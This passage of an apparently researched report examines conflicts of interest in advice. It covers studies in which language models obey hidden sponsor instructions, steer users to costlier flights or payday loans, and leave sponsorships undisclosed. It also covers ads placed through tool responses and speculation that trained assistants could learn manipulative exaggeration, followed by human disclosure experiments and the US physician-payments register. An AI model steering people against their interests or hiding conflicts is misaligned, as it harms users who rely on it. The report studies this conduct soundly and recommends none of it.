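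The website's standing instructions, which the customer does not see, named the sponsors to the models. One version read, "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". Another told the model to guide customers towards the sponsors' flights, and a third cited company guidelines that favoured them. The wording made no significant difference. Wu and colleagues drew the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline cannot explain the results.

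Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 per cent of the time, Qwen 3 Next 70 per cent, GPT-5.1 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 28 per cent. Larger models did not reliably treat customers better than smaller ones. They did in the Claude and Gemini families and, to a lesser extent, in the GPT family, but they treated customers worse in the other four families.

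Wu and colleagues regard the instruction as a suggestion that leaves the decision to the model. This is a fair reading of "please prioritize", but a model that recommends the sponsored flight is still following the website's instruction. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model obeys the business as well as how it weighs interests itself. The distinction hardly matters to the customer. If two funds were nearly identical and one was twice the price, a broker would struggle to justify recommending the expensive one under Reg BI, even if his employer had told him to.

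### The customer's wealth and the size of the commission

On average, the models gave the sponsored recommendation to customers who seemed well off 64 per cent of the time and to customers who seemed poor 49 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 62 percentage points. Having the models reason before answering raised the rate for well-off customers by 17.5 points and had no clear effect for poorer ones.

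The wealthy customers in these trials had jobs such as neurosurgeon or law-firm attorney, and the poorer ones had jobs such as fast-food or warehouse work. But the wealthy customers also wanted to travel for a concert or a holiday, while the poorer ones needed to travel because of urgent problems with family, work or housing. Some of the gap may therefore reflect sympathy for customers in trouble rather than an estimate of what they could afford.

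A further experiment specified the customer's wealth, from 400 to 200,000 dollars, and the website's commission, at 1, 10 or 20 per cent. If $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and the ordinary flight, $w$ is the customer's wealth and $r$ is the commission rate, Wu and colleagues model the probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight as

$$P = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r c_s\right)$$

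Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability, $\alpha$ is the model's basic tendency to favour sponsors, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how strongly it responds to the customer's cost and the website's gain. Most models had a strong basic tendency to favour sponsors and responded to the customer's cost, but they responded less consistently to the commission.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the customer's wealth from 500 to 200,000 dollars increased the share of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed it by at most 7. For the poorest customers, the share was only 15 per cent at the lowest commission and fell to 10 per cent at the highest. This small effect therefore cannot be explained by Wu and colleagues'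 suggestion that commissions might seem unimportant because some models already favoured sponsors nearly every time.

The adviser in Inderst and Ottaviani's model responds to the size of the commission because he keeps the money. A language model doesn't keep any of the money, and in these tests the instruction to favour sponsors mattered far more than how much they paid. An examiner looking for bias should therefore read the system's instructions as well as the firm's payment records. The examiner can understand an instruction to favour certain airlines without knowing anything about flights, but won't find such an instruction if the firm built the preference into the system through training.

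Wu and colleagues also kept the sponsorship instruction and added one to act only in the customer's best interests. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less, but often still more than the new instruction allowed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90 per cent of the time. Writing a best-interest duty into a system's instructions therefore does not guarantee that the system will follow it.

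### Hidden sponsorship and predatory loans

In a second task, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked the model to book it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81 to 94 per cent of trials, depending on the customer and on whether the model reasoned first. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, journey times or stops. But on average, 21 per cent of the responses that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price, and 65 per cent did not disclose the sponsorship.

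Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer had chosen, but when it mentioned the sponsored flight, it did not disclose the sponsorship at least 95 per cent of the time. A model whose recommendations are among the most loyal to customers can therefore still be among the least likely to disclose conflicts of interest. The models had no instruction to disclose the sponsorship, so the omission may not have been deliberate.

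The 65 per cent figure is also less certain than it looks, because Wu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge the responses. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies from their own trials to several judges. GPT-4o flagged concealed sponsorship in 33 per cent of them, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in only 5 per cent. The judges agreed much better on whether a reply had mentioned the sponsored flight.

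In the more troubling loan experiment, the user described a financial emergency, such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent or unable to pay for a younger brother's insulin. Wu and colleagues named two payday lenders as sponsors in the model's instructions and asked it to promote them when it believed this "necessary for the user's benefit". Payday loans are short-term and expensive, and can trap borrowers in debt. Of the ten models whose results the paper shows, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested the lenders in at most 1 per cent of trials. The other nine suggested them in at least 60 per cent, and GPT-5 Mini did so in 100 per cent when it reasoned little.

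In the loan test, models were told to promote a lender only if this would benefit the user, so a model could follow its instruction fully without mentioning one. On the flight website, a model had to favour the expensive airline to follow its instruction fully. The instruction is therefore a weaker excuse for promoting a lender than for favouring the airline. Models that promoted a lender either treated a payday loan as helpful to the user or did not apply the condition.

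### Asking for a neutral table

Maier and colleagues repeated Wu's main tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. At least two of the open-weight models were released after Wu and colleagues chose theirs. The open-weight models picked the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials, ranging from 17 per cent for Phi-4-mini to 81 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. The general finding therefore holds for a largely different set of models.

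They then tested what a customer could do about it. Each of four short requests, added to the customer's message, reduced the share of sponsored recommendations:

| Request added by the customer | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
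| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The table may have added little, although the paper's title credits it with the result. The request that worked best also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone brought the open-weight models down to 2.4 per cent. Maier and colleagues did not test a table without the instruction. Giving the model a criterion that leaves it no room to favour a sponsor seems to work. Asking it to be independent, which is closer to the language of a fiduciary duty, worked much less well.

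A client can use this method only if she knows the right criterion. Price is enough to choose between two similar flights, as it was for the two index funds, but not to decide whether to leave a pension scheme or have an operation. The researchers in the experiment had also given the model both flights. Many real clients lack that advantage, and a table made from a biased list of options will be biased too.

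Maier and colleagues did not try the four requests on the loan case, so their work does not show whether a similar request would protect a user there. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lending in all 200 trials, and the ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. A computer program counted as a promotion any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even as part of a warning. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and put the resulting error below 2 per cent, but 30 replies are too few to show that, because even with no errors among them the true rate could be close to 10 per cent. With an error of that size, most of the replies counted would still be promotions.

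A table would probably help less with the loans. A comparison of two payday lenders might show which was cheaper but leave out the option of asking the landlord for more time. Someone who needs money for insulin today may also not stop to compare anything. Maier and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only remaining control. Claude Opus 4.5's results suggest that a developer can build a model that rarely promotes such loans, at least under this instruction.

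### How people respond to sponsored persuasion

None of these tests involved real customers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people who often read e-books choose one to receive, and secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. With a chatbot that only showed sponsored books first, 26.8 per cent did, which was not significantly more. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2 per cent.

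Only 22 per cent of the people in that last group noticed the steering, and a "Sponsored" label with a warning did not significantly reduce its effect. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, only 15 per cent noticed, but it persuaded fewer people (40.7 per cent).

Salvi and colleagues used five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them. Their results may differ from Wu's because of the stronger instruction, or because a randomly sponsored book is as likely to be good as any other. Because the sponsorship was random, the experiment also does not show that people ended up with worse books. People the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points. People can stand by a choice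 that somebody else paid to influence, so a client's later satisfaction is poor evidence that her adviser served her well.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes that travel companies measure such steering themselves. A simulated traveller considers the same holiday package twice, once after a message from a model that knows about commissions and once after a plain factual description. When one model played the traveller, it accepted the package 11 more times across 143 pairs after the first kind of message, a difference of 7.7 percentage points. Liu chose cases in which the traveller was close to undecided, so the effect across all customers would probably be smaller. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the commission from that of sales language in general. A sales message from a model that knew nothing about commissions would be a better control.

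### Payments that act before the recommendation

The most capable models in Wu's flight test date from 2025, and OpenAI has since moved from GPT-5.1 to the GPT-6 series. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested one of the newer models, GPT-6 Sol, on a different task. The model asked a simulated shopper one question about what she wanted. A separate recommender, which was given no information about any sponsor, then chose between two products based on her answer.

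When GPT-6 Sol was told that the platform would benefit from selling the sponsored product but that it should stay helpful, the recommender chose that product in 40 per cent of the 40 cases, the same share as after a neutral question. When GPT-6 Sol was told to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's, the share rose to 70 per cent. These results don't show that newer models have become more loyal in general, because Li's mild instruction concerned only the question, and the cases were few, artificial and built on a single template.

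In one of Li's examples of the method, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, and its rival is much better on a third feature. The model's question is whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two shoppers truthfully answer "comfort" and get the sponsored pair, although one of them cares most about the third feature. A reviewer who checked only whether the recommendation matched the answer would find nothing wrong. When Li had a language model judge 20 of the one-sided cases, it rated every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. It detected the problem only when it also had to check whether the question had covered the real trade-off. A review that checks only whether advice matches a client's answers would miss a biased risk questionnaire for the same reason.

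Sponsors can also pay for the information that reaches an AI adviser. Many systems look things up through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101,363 openly accessible MCP services in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising in 0.57 per cent. Of the 6,499 ads collected, 9.3 per cent carried an explicit sponsored label, and about 65 per cent of the links hid their destinations. Many tools returned different ads when a query showed an intention to buy. The survey excluded services that require a login, so advertising may be more common than it found.

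Ads in tool responses are still rare, and they differ from the ads that most chatbot users see. OpenAI shows ads below ChatGPT's answers to some users, while Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). An ad in a tool's response becomes part of the material the model uses to write its answer, and the model may mention the product without labeling it as an ad. On about half of the services that returned ads, the tool's operator had placed them itself. A chatbot's developer could therefore refuse all advertising money and still pass on paid recommendations, which an auditor who traced only the developer's income would miss.

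## What happens when advisers disclose conflicts to clients

US brokerage firms and investment advisers can keep many of their conflicts of interest if they disclose them, which leaves clients to protect themselves. Regulators like disclosure because it costs little, and advisers accept it because it barely affects their business.

### What a client has to do with a disclosure

To benefit directly from a disclosure, a client must

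1. notice it and accept that it applies to her own adviser,
2. work out which way the conflict pushes the advice, and how far,
3. correct her judgement by that amount, and
4. feel free to refuse the advice.

Cain argues in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can itself harm the client, for instance by changing what the adviser tells her, and that it works only if she corrects for any such harm.

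Suppose an adviser values a stake in a rental property for a client who will pay whatever she believes it is worth. The stake is worth 100,000 dollars, and the adviser earns more if she pays more. If she doesn't know this about his pay, he says 110,000, and she overpays by 10,000. If he has to disclose it, she knows his figure is probably too high but not by how much, so she takes off 10,000. She pays the right price if he still says 110,000. But if he now says 125,000, she pays 115,000, which is 5,000 more than she would have paid without the disclosure.

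If the adviser inflates the value by $x$ and the client deducts $d$, she overpays by

$$x - d$$

Disclosure usually increases $d$, but it helps her only if $x$ grows by less than $d$ does.

A client can lose even if the amount she deducts from her adviser's valuations is right on average. If half of all advisers are honest and the other half add 20,000 dollars, she might sensibly take 10,000 off every valuation. She then overpays by 10,000 when her adviser is dishonest, and undervalues the property by 10,000 when he is honest, so she may miss a good purchase.

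Many clients do not recognise that a conflict could affect the advice they receive. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) cites a study in which more than 90 per cent of patients had little or no worry about financial ties between drug companies and researchers or their institutions. Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that conflicts might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being affected.

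Clients can draw the wrong conclusion from a disclosure. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that a blogger's disclosure could make readers trust the blogger's expertise more, which made the blog more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

### Coin jars and house prices

In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which 147 students played advisers or clients. The clients guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about a metre away. The advisers examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30.

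Some advisers earned more when the client guessed a jar's value accurately, and the client was told this in a note. The others earned more when the client guessed too high. Half of these conflicts were not disclosed, and the rest were disclosed in a note in large bold type under the advice. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Client's average guess | Client's average error | Client's earnings per jar |
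|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High guesses, secret | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Clients who read about the conflict became more sceptical. The gap between their guesses and the advice was about $4 wider than among clients whose advisers wanted accuracy, but the advice they received was nearly $8 higher.

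The use of coin jars makes the result harder to interpret, because most people undervalue a jar of coins and inflated advice sometimes pushed clients' guesses closer to the true value. This explains why clients whose advisers had undisclosed conflicts guessed about as accurately as those whose advisers wanted them to guess accurately. Disclosure clearly increased clients' errors, but the fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

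The three researchers avoided this problem in a second experiment with 261 participants, in which clients estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000, and people judged the prices fairly well. Advisers also knew the tax valuations and the prices of similar houses. Those with a conflict to disclose had to copy out by hand a sentence explaining it.

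Cain reports that disclosing the conflict raised the average advice from about $236,000 to $255,000. Clients also discounted the advice more, by about $26,000 instead of $11,000, but not by enough to offset the increase. Their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, a statistically significant drop. Each client kept the same adviser for all four houses and learned the true price of the previous house before the third and fourth rounds, but this did not noticeably help. Two rounds of feedback are not many, though most people who buy a house or leave a pension scheme get none.

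Knowing the direction of a bias may not be enough to undo it. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing figures that were 50 per cent too high or too low. Some also read that the figures came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high, or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still followed the figures.

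### Why advisers exaggerate more

Cain and his co-authors proposed two reasons why disclosure might make advice worse. In strategic exaggeration, an adviser expects the client to discount his advice, so he inflates it further. In moral licensing, he feels less guilty about slanting his advice because the client has been warned.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested strategic exaggeration and moral licensing separately. Loewenstein and colleagues describe the evidence for strategic exaggeration as mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure slanted it more, but a smaller group slanted it less because they expected clients to discount advice that was too obviously exaggerated. The evidence for moral licensing was clearer. People judged it less unethical to mislead a client if a disclosure came first.

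That result concerns what people think of biased advice, which may differ from what they would do themselves. Strategic exaggeration is also a puzzling explanation, as Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge, because an adviser who can earn more by exaggerating more has no obvious reason to wait for a disclosure. The explanation makes sense only if something, such as conscience or fear of not being believed, was holding the adviser back before the disclosure.

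### Distrusting the advice and following it anyway

A client who fully understands an adviser's conflict may still find it hard to refuse the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and had half of them, acting as clients, choose between two lotteries for small prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. In an earlier test, 98 per cent of people had preferred lottery A. The clients could see every prize in both lotteries, so they did not need the adviser's knowledge to choose.

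Conflicted advisers were entered in a prize draw only if their client picked lottery B. The share of clients who picked B was 42 per cent when advisers kept this secret and 76 per cent when they disclosed it. Among clients whose adviser had recommended B, those who read the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort at the thought of turning him down.

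Disclosing a conflict can pressure clients to follow the advice. Once both people know that the adviser will gain from a choice, the disclosure can sound like a request for a favour, which Sah and colleagues call the panhandler effect. Clients may also fear that refusing will look like an accusation. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found this fear whether the conflict was large or small, and whether the law required the disclosure or the adviser volunteered it.

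The stakes in the first experiment were low, so clients might have picked the worse lottery out of politeness. In a second experiment with 124 people, Sah and colleagues raised the top prize to a $50 voucher. This time 30 per cent of clients picked the worse lottery without disclosure and 75 per cent with it. But the better lottery was still worth only about $5 more per roll on average. Someone deciding whether to give up a guaranteed pension has far more reason to reject an adviser's recommendation, even if doing so is awkward.

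Clients felt less pressure to follow the advice when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. In a third experiment, 75 per cent of clients picked the worse lottery when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 53 per cent when they learned of it from a private note. The adviser did not know about the note, so refusing the advice would not have looked like an accusation. Clients also resisted the advice better when they could decide in private or change their minds later. Loewenstein and colleagues report that a cooling-off period also helped, and suggest that patients should make some decisions at home, such as whether to join a drug trial.

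These remedies may only undo the damage that disclosure causes. After reading the private note, 53 per cent of participants picked the worse lottery, compared with 42 and 30 per cent of those who received no disclosure in the earlier experiments. The comparison is rough because the prizes and participants differed.

The lottery experiments also give some evidence of moral licensing among advisers. An adviser whose client had picked B could choose either lottery for himself. In the first experiment, 62 per cent of those who had disclosed their conflict took the better lottery, A, compared with 33 per cent of those who had not. Sah and colleagues suggest that advisers with a secret conflict took B to persuade themselves they had not misled anyone. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and not statistically significant.

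### Advisers who can refuse a conflict

In the experiments with jars, houses and lotteries, advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when they can. Clients estimated how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled but could see only nine of them, while advisers knew the exact number. A client earned $5 for an estimate within ten dots of the correct number.

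When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure made their advice worse, as in the earlier studies. They overstated the number of dots by an average of 92 with disclosure, compared with 29 without it.

In the next experiment, 101 advisers chose between earning $5 if the client's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63 per cent chose the conflicted $10 reward, compared with 33 per cent when advisers knew that the client would learn of their choice. With disclosure, the share of clients who gave an accurate estimate rose from 14 to 35 per cent, and clients' average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73.

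A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, gave a similar result. Thirty-nine per cent of advisers accepted the conflict when it stayed secret, compared with 23 per cent when disclosure was voluntary and 16 per cent when it was mandatory. Every adviser who refused the conflict under voluntary disclosure chose to tell the client so.

The clients in these experiments did better mainly because more of them had an honest adviser, not because they had learned to correct for biased advice. Disclosure that works this way avoids most of the four steps. Sah and Loewenstein add that disclosure puts more pressure on advisers with larger conflicts, because a doctor who has to reveal a free holiday risks more embarrassment than one who has to reveal a free pen.

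However, this works only if advisers can refuse the conflict and care what clients think. A salesperson paid only by commission can refuse the conflict only by quitting, although the employer could change how it pays. Refusing a conflict also costs more in practice than in a game with a $10 prize. The finding is still the best evidence that disclosure can help clients who do not know what to do with it. Public registers of payments to physicians, which the next section examines, might work in the same way.

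### Ratings, feedback and penalties

Critics of the coin-jar experiment pointed out that its advisers had nothing to lose. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* added reputations to the experiment. In this version, 72 people played advisers or clients over many rounds. Clients rated their advisers from one to five stars, and later clients could choose an adviser by average rating. An adviser earned $0.75 for each client who chose him, plus $0.50 if the client then picked a particular jar of coins.

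The advisers favoured the jar that earned them the bonus only when the conflict was disclosed. They then valued a jar about 52 cents higher when it carried the bonus than when it did not. Ratings therefore prevented biased advice only when clients did not know about the conflict. Clients who saw the disclosure were also about 12 per cent less likely to pick the jar without the bonus, other things being equal, perhaps because they wanted to help the adviser.

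Deck and Tracy acknowledge that these advisers' conflict was small, because most of their income came from attracting clients. Clients also learned the value of the jar they had picked and, roughly, that of the other jar. A pension client without such feedback would mostly be rating how pleasant her adviser was.

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found disclosure more useful. Clients in their study could choose how much to invest, and the adviser earned no extra money if they invested nothing. Under these rules, disclosure alone did not make advisers more biased, but it did not reduce their bias enough either. In some groups, clients could also pay to penalise an adviser for bad advice. When clients had both the disclosure and this power, the advice was much less biased and the clients' estimates were more accurate.

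Church and Kuang reasoned that letting clients punish advisers would do little by itself, because a client who knows of no conflict has no reason to suspect her adviser. In their experiment, the client learned from disclosure when to be suspicious, and the adviser had reason to fear her suspicion because she could penalize him. Real clients can complain or sue, but only if they can show that the advice was bad.

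In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that the experiments supporting disclosure make dishonest advice unrealistically easy to identify. In Church and Kuang's game, the system automatically punished any bad adviser whom a client chose to sanction. Cain and Banker also describe an experiment by Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt in which disclosure reduced bias when clients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Those advisers knew the answer to within a narrow range, so feedback often proved that an adviser had lied. Later work by Sah found that disclosure reduced bias where professional norms put the client first. Cain and Banker reply that this finding shows at most a reduction in intentional lies. They argue that most real advisers who give biased advice sincerely believe it, or can at least plausibly claim to.

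This objection is strong where nobody can easily judge the advice, as with many pensions and operations. But the dots experiment suggests that the effect of disclosure depends on whether the client can discover a lie, not on whether the adviser knows he is lying. The advisers in that experiment knew the exact answer, so most of their inflated advice was knowingly false. Disclosure still made it worse because the clients could not check it.

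Cain and Banker's demand for realism also applies to the coin-jar experiments, in which clients could not walk away and advisers owed them no legal duty. When Church and Kuang let clients walk away, the harm from disclosure disappeared. The evidence that disclosure alone does little to protect clients is therefore stronger than the evidence that it usually harms them.

A second opinion can help clients correct for a disclosed conflict. When Cain and colleagues gave clients one conflicted adviser and one unconflicted adviser, the clients gave the conflicted advice less weight. But Loewenstein and colleagues report that this worked only when clients knew which adviser had the conflict, the biased advice was clearly biased, and both opinions arrived at the same time. Two plausible pension recommendations given a month apart would not meet the last two conditions.

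### What carries over to an AI adviser

In their book experiment with chatbots and real people, Salvi and colleagues found that a "Sponsored" label and a warning did not significantly weaken the chatbot's persuasion. The sponsorship was random, so people had little reason to resist. A label might do more when the sponsored product is clearly overpriced. Most other claims about disclosure by AI advisers are inferred from experiments with human advisers.

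Moral licensing is the effect least likely to carry over to AI advisers, because it works by relieving guilt and there is no good reason to assume an AI system feels any. A language model might still reproduce the pattern, since it learns from the writing of people who behave this way. Managers who decide how a firm's assistant sells can also feel licensed. A manager who has approved a clear label on sponsored answers may be more comfortable telling the system to push the sponsor's product harder.

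An AI system could learn strategic exaggeration in training without anyone intending it. If a developer shows clients a conflict label and rewards the system for completed sales, training will favour whatever wording gets clients to buy despite the label. A system whose only goal was sales would have no moral restraint for disclosure to weaken, but disclosure could still change its methods. For example, it might learn to present the disclosure as proof of its honesty or expertise.

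A superhuman adviser could also predict how much each client would discount its advice. In the property example, if it wanted a client to overpay by 10,000 dollars and expected her to deduct 10,000 from its estimate, it would inflate the value by 20,000. She would lose as much as if she had never read the disclosure. A human adviser has to guess the deduction and may inflate the value too much, which makes the client suspicious. Inflating a figure fails when the client can check it herself, as she can with a fund's published fee.

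The size of an AI adviser's bias is harder to disclose because it may depend little on the size of the payment, as in the flight-booking tests. A client who read that a website earned a 1 per cent commission would probably infer a small bias, and she could be badly wrong. If the bias came from the training data, the developer might not know how large it was or even that it existed. An honest developer could then say only that the advice may be biased. In the experiment with the 112 students, a similarly vague warning had no significant effect.

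A developer can measure some of an advice system's biases by testing it twice on the same invented clients, the second time with the developer's own fund labelled as a competitor's. If the system recommends the fund to 60 per cent of clients in the first test and 35 per cent in the second, the developer can disclose both figures. A client could judge the size of the bias much better from these figures than from a commission rate. She would still have to correct for the bias, and an average could mislead her if the system steered some clients more than others.

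The pressure to comply may be weaker with an AI adviser. A client who refuses a program's advice doesn't insult anyone, and she can close the app and decide in private. But she might feel some of the same pressure from an assistant she talks to every day that seems to care about her. A regulator could require that someone other than the assistant make the disclosure, and that there be a delay before the order goes through. An inspector could check both requirements without understanding the advice.

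Disclosure might do the most good by leading firms to refuse conflicts. The firm that offers an AI adviser, not the AI itself, chooses who pays for it. If the firm had to show every client a prominent list of its sponsors, it might decide, as many of Sah and Loewenstein's advisers did, that the money was not worth the loss of trust. A firm that advertised an assistant without sponsors would pressure its competitors. Because the firm would make this choice before the assistant gave any advice, the client could benefit without having to outthink a superhuman adviser.

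## Public registers of payments to physicians

In the United States, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires companies that pay physicians to report the payments to the government. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, publishes the reports under each physician's name in a searchable database called Open Payments. According to CMS's *Open Payments Program Year 2025* (2026), the database gives patients information for their health care decisions. It does not prohibit any payments, and an entry does not mean that the physician did anything wrong.

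### What companies must report

Makers of drugs, devices and medical supplies that federal health programmes pay for must report their payments to physicians; the physicians do not have to. For each payment, the Act requires the recipient's name, the amount, the date, the form (such as cash or stock), the reason (such as consulting, food, travel or research) and any product it concerned. Companies must also report ownership stakes that physicians or their close relatives hold in them, apart from publicly traded shares. The Social Security Administration's *Transparency Reports and Reporting of Physician Ownership or Investment Interests* contains the full text.

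Congress set the reporting threshold at $10 for a single payment and $100 for a year's total, both rising with inflation. CMS's *Data Collection* gives the 2026 figures as $13.82 and $138.13. Suppose a sales representative brings a physician sandwiches worth $13.50 each over the year. After ten sandwiches, worth $135, the company has nothing to report. The eleventh takes the total to $148.50, and the company must then report all eleven. Each company counts only its own payments, so ten companies could together give the same physician $1,350 worth of sandwiches in a year and report none of them.

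Companies submit each calendar year's payments by the end of March. Physicians then have 45 days to review the entries, and companies have another 15 days to correct them. A physician who disputes an entry has to settle the matter with the company, because CMS does not mediate. If they cannot agree in time, CMS publishes the entry and marks it as disputed, according to CMS's *Dispute and Correction*. CMS publishes the data by 30 June, so a payment made in January 2025 became public almost 18 months later.

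A company faces a penalty for each faulty or missing entry, up to an annual cap. eCFR's *Penalties for failure to report* sets one cap for ordinary failures and another for knowing ones. Adjusted for inflation, these are $216,490 and $1,443,275. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026) shows that the drug company AbbVie made $156 million of payments unrelated to research in 2024. The two caps together equal about 1 per cent of that amount. In the year to September 2025, CMS contacted 1,211 companies about compliance, completed four audits, sent nine warning letters and imposed no penalties.

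The Act originally covered payments to physicians, a term that includes dentists and optometrists, and to teaching hospitals. A 2018 law added physician assistants, nurse practitioners, clinical nurse specialists, nurse anaesthetists and midwives, beginning with payments made in 2021.

### The latest totals and the gaps in them

Companies reported $14.67 billion in payments and ownership interests for 2025, up from $13.18 billion for 2024. CMS's *Data Overview* divides the 2025 total, published in 2026, into $9.50 billion for research, $3.92 billion in general payments and $1.25 billion in ownership interests. The records cover 667,898 physicians, 362,261 other clinicians and 1,327 teaching hospitals.

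These totals are a poor guide to what individual physicians earn. *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators* (Han, 2026) covers $33.9 billion in research payments from 2016 to 2022 for studies led by physicians. Of this, 78.5 per cent went through entities other than physicians or teaching hospitals. The rules do not require a company to separate a study's expenses from the physician's own pay. A single product can also distort the total for general payments. MedScout (2026), a company that sells market data, attributes more than $538 million of the 2025 payments to one Covid vaccine, almost all of it a royalty to one hospital.

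Companies do not have to report free samples for patients, educational materials for patients, discounts, rebates or short loans of equipment. They also do not have to report payments to their own employees or to medical residents. CMS can delay publishing payments for research on a new product until the product is approved, for up to four years. The Act also does not cover payments to patient advocacy organisations, although a bill introduced in September 2025 would add them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Expand Sunshine Act Reporting for Manufacturers* (2025).

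The register also omits what a physician earns from the treatment itself. The Swiss dentists who recommended needless fillings stood to profit from the work even without payments from a manufacturer, and the register does not show when an American surgeon earns more by operating.

### Whether payments change prescribing

Companies have good reason to pay physicians who already prescribe their drugs or who treat many patients who might need them. A correlation between payments and prescriptions therefore does not show that the payments changed what physicians prescribed. MedScout found that payments and prescriptions for 23 branded drugs moved in the same direction about seven times out of ten, but a company's plans for a drug could drive both. For example, as the patent on AbbVie's Humira expired, prescription claims fell by 62 per cent. AbbVie spent $725,000 on payments tied to Humira over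 three years, compared with $111 million for Skyrizi, one of the drugs replacing it.

*Pharmaceutical Industry-Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong and colleagues, 2016) covered 279,669 physicians and four heavily promoted drugs. Most payments were meals, which cost less than $20 on average. Physicians who had received a single meal linked to one of the drugs were more likely to prescribe it over its alternatives than those who had received none. The odds were 18 per cent higher for a cholesterol drug and more than twice as high for an antidepressant. But representatives may have bought meals for physicians who already preferred their drug, so the study does not establish that the meals changed prescribing.

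A review by Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2021), *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?*, found a positive association in 89 of 101 analyses from 36 studies. The consistency is impressive, but the studies could all be wrong in the same direction if they share a weakness.

In *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) compared each physician's prescribing of a drug before and after a payment, so a lasting preference for the drug could not explain the result. Paid and unpaid physicians had followed similar trends before the payments, and the paid physicians' prescribing rose in the months afterward. A company might still time its visits to a physician's growing interest, but a sudden rise after similar trends is good evidence that payments have an effect.

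In the same study, physicians prescribed slightly less effective drugs after a payment, but the difference was probably too small to matter clinically. When five major drugs lost their patents, paid physicians switched their patients to generic versions as quickly as unpaid ones did.

Payments also affect physicians who receive none. Agha and Zeltzer (2022), in *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks*, followed prescriptions for drugs that prevent blood clots. After a large payment, the paid physicians and colleagues who shared patients with them prescribed more of these drugs. The colleagues accounted for about a quarter of the increase. A patient could therefore look up her physician in a register, find no payments, and still receive advice that a payment had influenced.

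### Whether publication changed payments or prescribing

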